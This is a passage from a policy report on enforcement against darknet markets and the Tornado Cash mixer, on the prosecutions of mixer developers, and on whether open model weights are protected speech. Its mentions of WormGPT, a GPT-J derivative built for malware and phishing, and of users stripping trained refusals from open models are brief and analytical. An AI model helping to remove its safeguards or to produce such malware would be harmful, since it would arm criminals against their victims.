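The latest of these operations, TorNado, ran from May 2025 to October 2026 and led to 354 arrests. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the operation targeted people who had used the same four markets or Archetyp, all of which were already offline. Police also pursued people who traded through forums, encrypted messaging services and single-seller shops. The United States made 132 of the arrests and seized more than 4.8 metric tons of drugs. Finland made only one arrest but questioned people 159 times, so the arrest count understates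 how many users the police contacted.

The risk to an ordinary buyer still seems small. Archetyp had more than 600,000 users and about 3,200 sellers. Even if all 354 people had used Archetyp, they would be about one in 1,700 of its users, or one in nine of its sellers if they had all sold there. Neither assumption is realistic, but a seller who makes thousands of sales leaves far more evidence than someone who buys twice a year, and the police have more reason to look for them.

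### After Hydra and Archetyp

Closing the Russian-language market Hydra may have reduced sales more than the earlier operations did. German police shut it down in April 2022 by seizing its servers in Germany. *Chainalysis Reports Highlights the Evolution of Illicit Activities in the Darknet Market*, a summary by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC of figures from the blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis, reports that payments to Tor markets dropped to around $2 billion in 2022 and have risen steadily since. The drop looks like suppression, although annual totals cannot separate the effect of Hydra's closure from everything else that happened that year. UNODC also reports that after Hydra closed, the trade shifted from a few dominant markets to a larger number of small, short-lived ones. By 2025 the four largest markets, Kraken, OMG, Mega and Blacksprut, all served mainly Russian speakers.

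What followed Archetyp's closure was closer to what followed AlphaBay's. Around 300 officers carried out the raids of June 11 to 13, 2025, and arrested seven people besides the administrator. The obvious alternative for users was Abacus, then the largest market for Western customers. Abacus took in $6.3 million that month, its highest monthly total, according to CyberInsider's *Largest Western darknet market Abacus vanishes in suspected exit scam*. In July it disappeared, apparently with its customers' money, so anyone who had moved there from Archetyp lost a second market within weeks, this time without police involvement.

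The effect of a police closure is hard to measure because Tor markets often end for other reasons, such as exit scams, hackers and voluntary retirement. UNODC puts the average life of a Tor market between 2010 and 2023 at one year and four months, so a market that police close might not have lasted much longer anyway. Archetyp, which had survived for over five years, was an exception.

Researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), who count drug listings on English-language Tor markets, found no lasting fall in listings after Archetyp and Abacus closed. They counted 30,501 listings in February 2025, while both markets were open. *Trends in the availability and types of drugs sold on the internet* (Man, Sutherland and colleagues, 2026) reports 26,462 in June, the month of the raids. The count rose to 39,288 by September (UNSW, 2025) and to 55,785 by May 2026.

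That is more than double the June figure, but the trade probably did not double. The researchers added three markets to their count in January 2026 and four in May, which accounts for some of the increase. They also missed most listings on Dark Matter, a fairly large market, in the final months, which lowered the May count. The upward trend over the year was not statistically significant. Listings are also only offers, and Man and colleagues warn that their figures do not measure sales.

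### How large is the trade now?

The best estimates put sales on Tor markets, mostly of drugs, at about $2 to 2.6 billion in 2025. UNODC puts the total at $2.5 billion. Chainalysis counted nearly $2.6 billion in cryptocurrency flowing to the markets, according to CybersecAsia's *US$2.6bn of crypto funds were poured into the Dark Web in 2025* (2026). TRM Labs, another blockchain-analysis company, estimated more than $1.7 billion for 2024. Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025* reports that TRM's figure rose 20% the next year, which would bring it to a little over $2 billion.

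Most of this money goes to markets that the recent Western operations did not touch. Batycka's *Russian-language darknet markets still dominate* reports that Russian-language markets received over 97% of the 2024 revenue that TRM Labs could see in Bitcoin and on the TRON blockchain, which leaves only about $50 million for all the others. The real amount must be higher, because many Western buyers pay with Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide payments. TRM Labs' *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam* estimates that Monero typically accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of a market's sales. On that basis, the Western trade would be worth perhaps $150 million to $200 million a year. It could be higher still, because nearly half of the markets that opened in 2024 accept only Monero, so almost none of their revenue can be counted.

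According to UNODC, drug sales on Tor markets grew rapidly for nine years but have been flat or falling since about 2020. Police action may be part of the reason, but dealers have also found an easier way to reach customers. Studies from Denmark, Finland, Germany, New Zealand and Sweden suggest that people are buying more drugs through social media, where retail sales now appear to be clearly larger than on the dark web.

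## What happened when states moved against cryptocurrency mixers?

Drug sellers and hackers use mixers to hide where their cryptocurrency came from, and so do people who simply don't want strangers to see their finances.

In a custodial mixer, customers send coins to an operator, who pools them and pays each customer back with other people's coins. The operator holds the coins and can keep records of who sent what, so police can pursue the operator much as they would the administrator of a Tor market. *zkMixer* (2025), a proposal for a new kind of mixer, lists the operators of Bitcoin Fog and Helix among those arrested. In March 2023, German and American authorities seized the servers of another custodial mixer, ChipMixer.

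Tornado Cash, which launched in 2019, is a set of smart contracts that work without an operator and are used mainly on the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers gave up control of the core contracts in 2020, and since then nobody has been able to alter those contracts or switch them off without changing Ethereum itself. When the US government sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, it could discourage people from using the program but could not stop it from running.

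### How Tornado Cash hides a payment

A user first chooses a pool. Each pool accepts only one amount, such as 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether (Ethereum's currency), so payments in a pool can't be told apart by size. The user's browser generates a random secret and sends the pool the money along with a digital fingerprint of the secret. The pool adds the fingerprint to a public list, but nobody can work out the secret from the fingerprint.

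Later, the user withdraws the same amount to a new address. The user's browser produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the fingerprints without revealing which one. The contract checks the proof and pays out. A one-time code submitted with the proof prevents anyone from using the same secret twice.

A new address has no ether to pay Ethereum's transaction fee, and funding it from an old address would recreate the link the user wants to break. Users therefore usually give the proof to a relayer, who submits it, pays the fee and keeps a small part of the withdrawal, for example 0.02 ether out of 1.

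Anyone can still see which addresses paid into a pool and when. If a thousand people have money in the 1-ether pool, a withdrawal could belong to any of them, but if only one person does, there is no privacy. Waiting before withdrawing improves privacy because other people deposit and withdraw in the meantime. If a government frightens other users away, the mixer becomes less useful to everyone who stays.

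### The sanctions of August 2022

On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, blacklisted Tornado Cash, including its website and the Ethereum addresses of its pools. Americans could no longer deal with it. Anyone in the United States who received money directly from Tornado Cash had to freeze and report it within ten business days, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About OFAC Sanctioning Crypto Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022). The Treasury had sanctioned another mixer, Blender.io, three months earlier, but Blender was a business with people in charge.

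The Treasury said that people had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash. That figure seems to include nearly every deposit, whether criminal or not. The quarterly figures in *Tornado Cash is coming back?*, an analysis by the blockchain-data company Bitquery, add up to about $7.4 billion in ether deposited by the end of June 2022. *Crypto privacy after sanctions* (Wu and Bear, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that about 70% of the volume was not illicit. Even so, TRM Labs' *Tornado Cash Volume Dramatically Reduced Post Sanctions* reports that North Korea alone had laundered roughly $1 billion through the mixer.

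These sanctions are the best available natural experiment on enforcement against decentralized software. They came as a surprise. The price of TORN, a token whose holders vote on how the project is run, reached a local peak the day before and then fell by about 60% in a few days. The core contracts stayed the same, so a change in use would reflect people's reactions rather than changes to the software. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in 2025, so researchers can check whether use recovered. The main weakness is that researchers had no similar, unsanctioned mixer for comparison, whereas the kino.to study could compare against other countries.

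### How far did use fall?

The most detailed study is *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examined deposits and withdrawals in the ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023. After the sanctions, average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307 and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341, a combined decrease of 72%.

The number of new addresses making deposits fell from about 297 a week to about 70. One person can have many addresses, so this only roughly measures how many people used the mixer. OFAC's rules mainly bind Americans, so even full compliance would not have brought use down to zero, and the ledger doesn't show where users live.

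After a rush of withdrawals from Tornado Cash's pools in August 2022, deposits began to exceed withdrawals. Brownworth and colleagues found that the pools for 0.1, 1 and 10 ether held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held less. They conclude that Tornado Cash could still provide privacy, although less effectively because it had fewer new users.

This recovery is less impressive than it sounds because the pre-sanctions average counts from January 2020, when Tornado Cash was a few weeks old and nearly empty. In addition, the 100-ether pool, which contains most of the money, lost about 4,300 ether on this measure, more than the other three pools gained combined. By Bitquery's count, the four pools held 213,623 ether at the end of June 2022, 87,962 at the end of September and 128,167 at the end of 2023.

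Other estimates of the fall in use range from 68% to 97%. The lowest is a Chainalysis figure for the first 30 days, reported in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) covers the period to October 1 of that year. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) followed Tornado Cash on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon blockchains until June 2025.

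| Source | What it measured | Time after the sanctions | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, in Blockworks | Value of money coming in | 30 days | 68% |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals | About 17 months | 72% |
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits | Under two months | 83% |
| Bitquery | Number of deposits | Two months | About 90% |
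| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains | One month | Over 90% |

The differences come largely from the choice of baseline. Chainalysis compared the first month with the month before it, when cryptocurrency prices were already low. Its later figure, a 93% drop, compares monthly inflows with the average before the sanctions, according to CryptoPotato's *Chainalysis Data Reveals 93% Drop in Tornado Cash Inflows Post-Sanctions*. Cristodaro and colleagues start from more than 3,800 deposits a week on Ethereum. They call this an average, but even the busiest quarter before the sanctions had about 1,730 a week by Bitquery's count, so their figure looks more like a peak.

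The disagreement about the money in the pools is more serious. Cristodaro and colleagues report that withdrawals exceeded deposits from August 2022 onward and that the Ethereum pools lost over two-thirds of their value within 18 months. Brownworth and colleagues, Wu and Bear, and Bitquery all found that deposits soon exceeded withdrawals again.

Cristodaro and colleagues' own deposit and withdrawal totals support the other researchers. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the Ethereum pools in June 2025, far more than Bitquery's figure for September 2022. Their claim of continuous outflows is therefore probably wrong for Ethereum. It may still be right for the other two blockchains, which the other studies of these flows did not cover.

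### Who made the sanctions work?

The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, which took away the easiest way to use the contracts. GitHub, which hosted the project's code, removed it and suspended the developers' accounts, then restored the code the following month. A determined user could still use the contracts, because the developers had already published the website's code and anybody with a copy could run it, but most people don't want to set up their own website to make a payment.

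Relayers also stopped work. Three of the largest processed their last withdrawal within days of the announcement, and seven of the ten largest never resumed, according to Bitquery. Major wallet programs blocked access to Tornado Cash or displayed warnings, and some companies that connect users to blockchains refused to pass on its transactions. Use fell by nearly the same percentage on BNB Smart Chain and Polygon, which have weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the major wallets use the same compliance software on all three blockchains.

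Some exchanges blocked transfers to and from Tornado Cash addresses. The share of depositors who had received their funds from an exchange fell from about 14% before the sanctions to less than 3% afterward, Wu and Bear report. The real drop may be smaller, since a customer could send the money to a private address first and deposit it from there. Exchanges had to avoid any exposure to Tornado Cash, and an industry representative quoted in Blockworks' *OFAC Lawsuit Details Crypto Industry’s Sanction Concerns* said that false alarms skyrocketed. Pranksters could cause such problems by sending people small, unrequested amounts from Tornado Cash.

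Stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to stay worth one dollar, faced the strictest control. The company that issues a stablecoin can often freeze the coins at any address, and Circle froze its stablecoin, USDC, at the sanctioned Tornado Cash addresses. Bitquery found that the pools for dollar stablecoins then received no deposits for two years, while deposits of ether, which no company can freeze, continued at roughly a quarter of their earlier pace.

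Issuers also freeze coins without waiting for a public sanction. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) examined 2,113 addresses frozen by the issuers of USDC and its larger rival USDT, containing about $1.5 billion. Over 94% of cases had no corresponding public OFAC listing.

The cryptocurrency exchange Garantex was better protected by having its operator in Russia than Tornado Cash was by having no operator. Garantex's average monthly inflows more than doubled after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022, according to the Chainalysis figures. American authorities probably could not reach Garantex's managers, but they could reach many of the companies that Tornado Cash users relied on.

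### Did Ethereum refuse the transactions?

A Tornado Cash transaction takes effect only when somebody includes it in a block. In August 2022 miners did this, and Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other miner, stopped including them after the sanctions. Ethereum replaced mining the following month. Under the new system, specialist firms called builders usually choose the transactions and offer finished blocks to validators. A randomly chosen validator proposes the next block, generally the one whose builder pays the most.

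Brownworth and colleagues studied twelve builders that together made about 79% of the blocks. In the first year of the sanctions, builders showed little sign of a general refusal to include Tornado Cash transactions, and the share of blocks containing them rose. On August 17, 2023, a federal district court upheld the sanctions. By the end of the month, builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun to exclude Tornado Cash transactions. Titan Builder handled nearly all of those that the twelve still accepted.

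Brownworth and colleagues consider this a fragile position, because Ethereum's resistance to censorship had come to depend on very few firms. But one willing builder may be enough to keep a mixer usable. Titan made 10.6% of Ethereum's blocks over the months studied, and Ethereum adds a block about every twelve seconds, so Titan produced one roughly every two minutes. That is a short wait for someone who may leave money in the pool for weeks. Blocking mixer transactions completely would have required Titan and all the smaller builders to refuse them too, and anyone can become a builder.

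Validators changed less. The two largest, which proposed 40% of the blocks, accepted blocks with Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some smaller ones never did. Validators can't see the contents of a block before choosing it, but they know who built it and can avoid certain builders. The roughly 7,500 computers that keep copies of the ledger were the last point at which such blocks could have been rejected, but Brownworth and colleagues saw no effort among them to do so.

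Money does not seem to explain why some validators and builders kept including Tornado Cash transactions, since blocks containing them paid up to 23% less in the extra fees that users offer for fast processing. Brownworth and colleagues attribute the behavior to philosophical reasons, but their evidence does not establish this, because a validator who never checked for these transactions would have behaved the same way. Some builders may also have believed that the sanctions did not apply to them, which would explain why so many changed their behavior after the court ruling.

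### Who left and who stayed?

Criminals seem to have been less willing than ordinary users to leave Tornado Cash. Wu and Bear cite a 2025 study that found attackers still used it in 78% of Ethereum-related security incidents through mid-2025. Remaining users also tended to make a deposit within a day of creating a new wallet, possibly to avoid identification. A hacker with stolen money already has more serious legal problems than a sanctions violation, while a person who wants to keep a salary private can easily decide that the risk isn't worth it.

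Some activity also moved to other services. Average daily transactions across all of Ethereum's privacy protocols fell by 48%, much less than the 97% fall that Wu and Bear found for Tornado Cash's main version. Railgun, a rival that checks deposits against lists of suspicious addresses, grew from 13% of mixer transactions on Ethereum's main network in 2022 to about 70% in 2025. Criminals also tried other mixers, which governments then sanctioned or seized. By 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely moved to services that exchange one cryptocurrency for another or transfer money between blockchains. Cristodaro and colleagues could not track these routes, so nobody knows how much of the lost activity moved elsewhere.

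### Van Loon v. Treasury

Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury soon after the sanctions. The sanctions rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the government block property in which foreigners have an interest. According to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024), the users argued that the unchangeable contracts were not property. They appealed after losing in the district court in August 2023, in a ruling that strongly affected builders.

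The Fifth Circuit ruled unanimously for the users on November 26, 2024. The Supreme Court had recently told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to government agencies, so the Fifth Circuit did not have to accept OFAC's broad definition of property. It reasoned that property ordinarily means something a person can own, and that nobody can own the core Tornado Cash contracts because nobody can prevent others from using them. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) summarizes the ruling.

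OFAC's regulations did not help the Treasury either. BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) explains that the regulations count contracts and services as property, but that an unchangeable smart contract is neither, despite its name.

The decision covers only the Tornado Cash contracts that no one could change, so it does not establish that code in general cannot be sanctioned. The lawsuit did not concern the contracts that people could change. Reed Smith's *The Fifth Circuit Limits OFAC's Ability to Sanction Crypto Transactions* notes that prosecutors could still pursue the people involved. In 2025, a jury convicted one of the founders on one of three charges. Congress could also rewrite the statute whose wording the court relied on.

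### Tornado Cash after the sanctions

The court ruling alone did not bring users back to Tornado Cash, and they had apparently been waiting for the Treasury to act. People made 3,827 deposits in the last quarter of 2024 and 4,398 in the next, about the same as a year earlier. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its blacklist on March 21, 2025, and in April deposits rose 69% and the number of depositing addresses rose 134%, according to Bitquery.

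Cristodaro and colleagues report no such recovery, although their data on Ethereum are almost the same as Bitquery's. They count about 202,000 deposits up to June 19, 2025, compared with Bitquery's 203,000 to the end of that month. Bitquery's quarterly figures show deposits more than doubling to 9,520 that spring, still less than half the number in spring 2022. The recovery would have looked small on a chart that included the earlier peak, and most of it came after their study ended.

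Tornado Cash had its busiest month ever in July 2026, with 11,419 deposits. Almost two-thirds of these went into the smallest pool, which received only 0.6% of the ether. In August the ether pools held about 273,000 ether, 27% more than the highest quarterly figure before the sanctions. But judging by the number of addresses, about a third fewer people used the mixer than before.

A larger share of the money also came from a few large users. The hundred largest depositing addresses supplied 42% of the ether after the sanctions ended, up from 24% before they began. On November 5, 2025, sixteen new addresses deposited nearly 107,000 ether in what Bitquery describes as a coordinated operation. On July 23, 2026, one hacker deposited $44 million of the day's $57 million, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026).

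Large deposits from a single source can make a mixer's pool look safer than it is. If one person makes half the deposits and an investigator recognizes them, everyone else has only the other half to hide among. DL News' *Tornado Cash volumes hit record high* reports that deposits by wallets tied to one cryptocurrency project made it harder for smaller users to conceal their identities.

The next large wave of withdrawals followed a security warning rather than sanctions. On December 6, 2026, after rapid advances in AI-assisted cryptography, the Ethereum Foundation warned that ordinary computers could attack a mathematical component of Tornado Cash's proofs. Someone able to forge a proof could withdraw other people's money from the pools, so the foundation advised users to take theirs out. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that Ethereum itself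 and ordinary wallets were safe.

By the next day, users had withdrawn $28.5 million of the roughly $460 million in Tornado Cash. Chainalysis called these the largest and most sustained outflows since the 2022 sanctions (Harrison, 2026, *Tornado Cash users withdraw $28M of ETH since BN256 cryptography warning*). The core contracts are immutable, so the developers can't repair them, just as the Treasury couldn't switch them off.

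## Can the authors and publishers of software be held responsible?

Nobody could switch off Tornado Cash, but governments could identify and prosecute its three founders. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the American sanctions of August 2022, and American prosecutors charged the other two a year later. In 2024 they also charged the founders of Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin wallet with a built-in mixer. All of them wrote software, but prosecutors said they also ran a service, and the cases are hard to interpret without distinguishing between these two activities.

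### The mixer developers

| Defendant | Charges | Outcome | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexey Pertsev, Tornado Cash (Netherlands) | Money laundering | Convicted in May 2024; five years and four months in prison | Released in early 2025 to prepare his appeal; no hearing date set as of mid-2026 |
| Roman Storm, Tornado Cash (New York) | Conspiring to launder money, to violate sanctions and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Convicted in August 2025 on the last charge; the jury deadlocked on the other two | Asked the judge in September 2025 to overturn the conviction |
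| Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, Samourai Wallet (New York) | Conspiring to launder money and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business | Pleaded guilty to the second charge; sentenced in November 2025 to five and four years | Rodriguez entered prison in December 2025 |

Pertsev worked on Tornado Cash openly, and investigators found him through his GitHub contributions, according to heise online's *Crypto money laundering with Tornado Cash*. The court's summary, Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars*, traces $1.2 billion in laundered ether to 36 thefts. Looser criteria raise the total to $2.2 billion, or about 30% of the value deposited by mid-2022, in line with the Federal Reserve estimate.

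Pertsev told the court that users were responsible for any abuse, and that he could not have prevented it because of the way Tornado Cash worked. The judges rejected both arguments. They found that Tornado Cash itself did the concealing, as its founders had designed it to. They said that if Pertsev had wanted the power to act against abuse, "then he should have built it in". They also relied on his knowledge of the abuse. The founders had discussed hacks and stolen deposits in their chat groups, and Pertsev kept improving the mixer until his arrest.

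The judges' second reason concerned the parts of the service that the founders ran. By 2022 holders of the TORN token formally governed the project. But the judges found that PepperSec, the developers' company, was in practice still responsible for the website and for how the relayer system worked, according to Digital Money Box's *Developing Financial Privacy Tools Was Today Criminalized by the Dutch Court*, which strongly criticizes the verdict. Prosecutors had accepted that the founders couldn't necessarily keep criminals away from the contracts, but argued that they could have done more to keep known criminal wallets off the website (Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Tornado Cash developer sentenced to more than five years imprisonment*).

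Pertsev's appeal lawyer, Judith de Boer, compares the conviction to blaming a car manufacturer for a getaway car. She also asks whether someone who can't change a program should be responsible for its use forever, as DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* reports from a 2026 panel discussion. Her second argument is stronger, because Pertsev's contracts would have kept working whatever he did. The car comparison is weaker because he kept improving the software while discussing its criminal use with colleagues, which a car manufacturer doesn't usually do. In *Tornado Cash* (2024), the Dutch law firm Hertoghs Advocaten says the central issues are what exactly he did and when he knew that particular payments were criminal, and it finds the judgment inadequate on both.

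In New York, Storm's lawyers argued that he had only developed software and had never agreed with criminals to launder money, according to IBTimes' *Tornado Cash Developer Sentenced To Over 5 Years In Prison* (2024). Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case in September 2024. She held that a business can transmit money under the criminal statute without controlling its customers' funds. The prosecution also pointed to the website, the relayers and the founders' profits from TORN, so the jury did not have to decide whether someone who published code and had no further involvement would be guilty. The jury's deadlock on the other two charges was not an acquittal, so prosecutors could try them again.

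Samourai's founders were much more clearly operators. Customers held their own keys, but the mixing depended on a server that the company ran and charged for, and it stopped when the authorities seized the server in April 2024. Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on their best argument, that a company which never holds its customers' coins isn't transmitting money. Before the indictment, staff at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that regulates money transmitters, had told prosecutors that its guidance suggested the same.

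### Writing code and running a service

A comparison with an ordinary custodial mixer shows the distinction most clearly. In September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran one such mixer, Bitcoin Fog. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the court ruled on whether prosecutors had brought the case in the right city and whether the forensic evidence tying Sterlingov to the mixer was reliable. An operator's main defense is to show that someone else ran the service. Storm and Pertsev never denied building Tornado Cash, but disputed whether building it was a crime.

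The US Justice Department has moved toward the developers' position. In April 2025 it told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers and wallets for the acts of their users. It then dropped the part of Storm's charge that concerned failure to register, but kept the part accusing him of knowingly helping to move criminal money. That August, after the verdict, a senior official said that writing code without bad intent is not a crime. A later administration can reverse this policy without Congress's approval.

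Under the American and Dutch cases, therefore, an author is clearly safe only if they publish the software but run no service, earn nothing from its use, and stop developing it once they learn that criminals rely on it. Under the US Supreme Court's Grokster rule on inducing infringement, the author also shouldn't advertise it to lawbreakers. Many developers of open-weight models would meet the condition of running no service, since a local model doesn't need one. Few would meet the condition on continued development, because any widely used model will have some criminal users and its developer will read about them.

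Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* describes WormGPT, a tool that criminals built on the open model GPT-J to write malware and phishing emails. Whoever offered WormGPT to criminals looks like an operator, and a prosecutor could treat that person much like Sterlingov. The researchers who published GPT-J are much further from the crime. They made a general text generator, whereas Tornado Cash had a single function, which the Dutch court considered money laundering whenever the money was stolen.

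The Dutch court's remark about building in a safeguard would also be an odd standard for open weights, because users can remove the refusals that a developer trains into a model. A court could conclude that the developer had done what was possible, or that a developer who knows the safeguard won't last shouldn't publish the model. The Pertsev judgment offers some support for both conclusions.

### Encryption, DVDs and guns

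Some software is useful as a file alone, without anyone running a service, so a state can punish people only for writing, publishing or using it. Three sets of American cases dealt with such files, and they are closer precedents for model weights than the mixer cases are.

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a military export. When Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, the State Department refused permission for both his paper and his source code, the version of a program that people write and read. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) follows the case through the courts. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations, so the licensing rule violated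 Bernstein's freedom of speech. The panel expressly made no ruling on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before more judges, and the government settled and let Bernstein post his work, so the famous ruling has no legal force.

Peter Junger, a law professor, brought a similar challenge so he could post encryption programs for a course. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed with him that the First Amendment protects source code, and sent the case back to a lower court because the government had meanwhile relaxed its rules. The Sixth Circuit added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

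The export rules did not keep encryption inside the United States. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. His supporters later exported the source code as a printed book, which was legal, and volunteers overseas scanned it back into digital form. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges.

A publisher lost the case over DeCSS, a short program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, released it in 1999, and film studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted it. The Second Circuit ruled in 2001 that the code was speech, but it upheld an order against posting the program or linking to it, reasoning that the order was aimed at what DeCSS did to a DVD and affected speech only incidentally. A Norwegian court later acquitted Johansen.

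The order bound Corley, but people copied the program to other sites and printed it on T-shirts, and anyone can still download free software that does the same job. American law did keep DVD-copying software out of electronics stores. 321 Studios, which sold a popular DVD-copying program, closed in 2004 after losing in court.

In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed posted designs for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. Users downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days before the State Department ordered the group to take them down, and copies remained on The Pirate Bay. The group sued, and in 2016 a divided Fifth Circuit refused to let it resume publication while the case continued, reasoning that the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary loss of a constitutional right. The majority did not decide whether the files were speech.

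The federal government settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and blocked the agreement. Since 2020, Commerce Department rules have required a license to post printer-ready gun files on the open internet, though the Liberator files are still easy to find.

In all three disputes, people who wanted the file could get it whatever the court decided. The legal pressure may still have affected use, but nobody seems to have measured that. DeCSS was short enough to fit on a shirt, and the Liberator files were small enough to email. Kimi K3's files are far larger, so copying them takes more bandwidth and time.

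### Are weights protected speech?

No American court has decided whether the First Amendment protects the publication of model weights. If it does, judges would scrutinize a ban much more closely than an ordinary product rule.

Rozenshtein thinks the speech protection given to source code generally doesn't extend to model weights. Source code is protected because people read it, whereas weights are a list of billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer can't understand without running the model or analyzing it by computer. Their main use is to make a machine do something. Conveying information about themselves isn't enough to make weights speech, because everything does that. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing somebody a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make padlocks speech.

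Mark and Scher (2025), who favor tighter control of AI, reach much the same conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*. They compare weights to object code, and expect courts to protect the algorithms used in training, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. The comparison is reasonable, although they rely on the Ninth Circuit for a point that its judges deliberately left open. Their distinction would also lead to the strange result that the government might be able to ban a dangerous file but have great difficulty banning a paper that explains how to make one. Courts allow the government to suppress research only when there is a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

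The case for protection usually starts from what a model produces. *AI + 1A* (Bartholdi, 2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive ideas from any source, and that developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse. The second argument relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated a social network's choice of which posts to show as a form of editing. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) draws on the same decision. Strict scrutiny is the hardest test in American constitutional law, and few restrictions pass it.

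The policy analyst Dean Ball read *Moody* differently. In Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?*, he noted that almost every justice had expressed doubt about whether using AI tools to sort posts counts as protected speech. He wasn't sure the First Amendment would stop onerous AI regulation. Two years later, in July 2026, Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* reported that Ball was calling for test cases.

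Bartholdi's argument concerns a model's outputs, and Rozenshtein supplies the further step needed to extend it to the weights. The government couldn't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code, since the ban would stop people from playing. A ban on weights could likewise violate the rights of people who want to use the model. Rozenshtein answers that most people use AI through a company's servers and don't need the weights. That was a fair answer in 2024, but it is weaker now that open-weight models are "surging in popularity" (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). It also doesn't help people who want a local model so that no company can see their questions.

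Much will depend on how a restriction is written, because judges are far more suspicious of rules aimed at content than of rules aimed at function. A rule against models that produce certain words or pictures targets content, while a rule against publishing models that can break into computer networks targets function, as the DeCSS order did. Elon Musk's company xAI has already brought one such dispute to federal court, suing in July 2026 to block Minnesota's ban on technology for making fake nude pictures of real people. Masnick, who calls the technology bad and the law "ridiculously overbroad", expects xAI to have the better constitutional argument (Masnick and Gellis, in *strict scrutiny*, a collection of posts from the blog Techdirt).

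In a proposal published in October 2026, Vagle says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections either way. Those protections could follow older cases about film censorship. The Supreme Court allowed cities to license films before they were shown, but only if the censor decided quickly, a court could promptly review the decision, and the censor had the burden of proving that the film was unprotected. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI models could survive a First Amendment challenge on similar terms, with clear standards for refusing a license.

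This approach is attractive because it would stand whichever way a court ruled on weights. But an official with a short deadline and the burden of proof will have to approve some models whose dangers nobody has yet established, and weights can't be recalled later. Mark and Scher doubt that ordinary administrative procedure can keep up with AI, and they believe an agency would need new legislation from Congress before it could license models. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings have left the federal government a narrow path.

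European law puts less weight on whether something counts as speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but allows restrictions that have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and are necessary in a democratic society. A European judge could accept that model weights are expression and still uphold a ban as proportionate. Free expression doesn't appear in the Dutch court's summary of the Pertsev case, though an American defendant would have raised it early.

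The EU's AI Act already addresses open weights. Nobel and colleagues point to a recital that includes weights among the things a developer may release under a free license, and the Act excuses such developers from some paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. A European government that wanted to restrict publication would therefore have to show that the restriction was proportionate and supported by evidence, and it might fail, but it probably wouldn't have to defend its power to regulate publication at all, as it would in the US.

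### Do prosecutions deter other authors?

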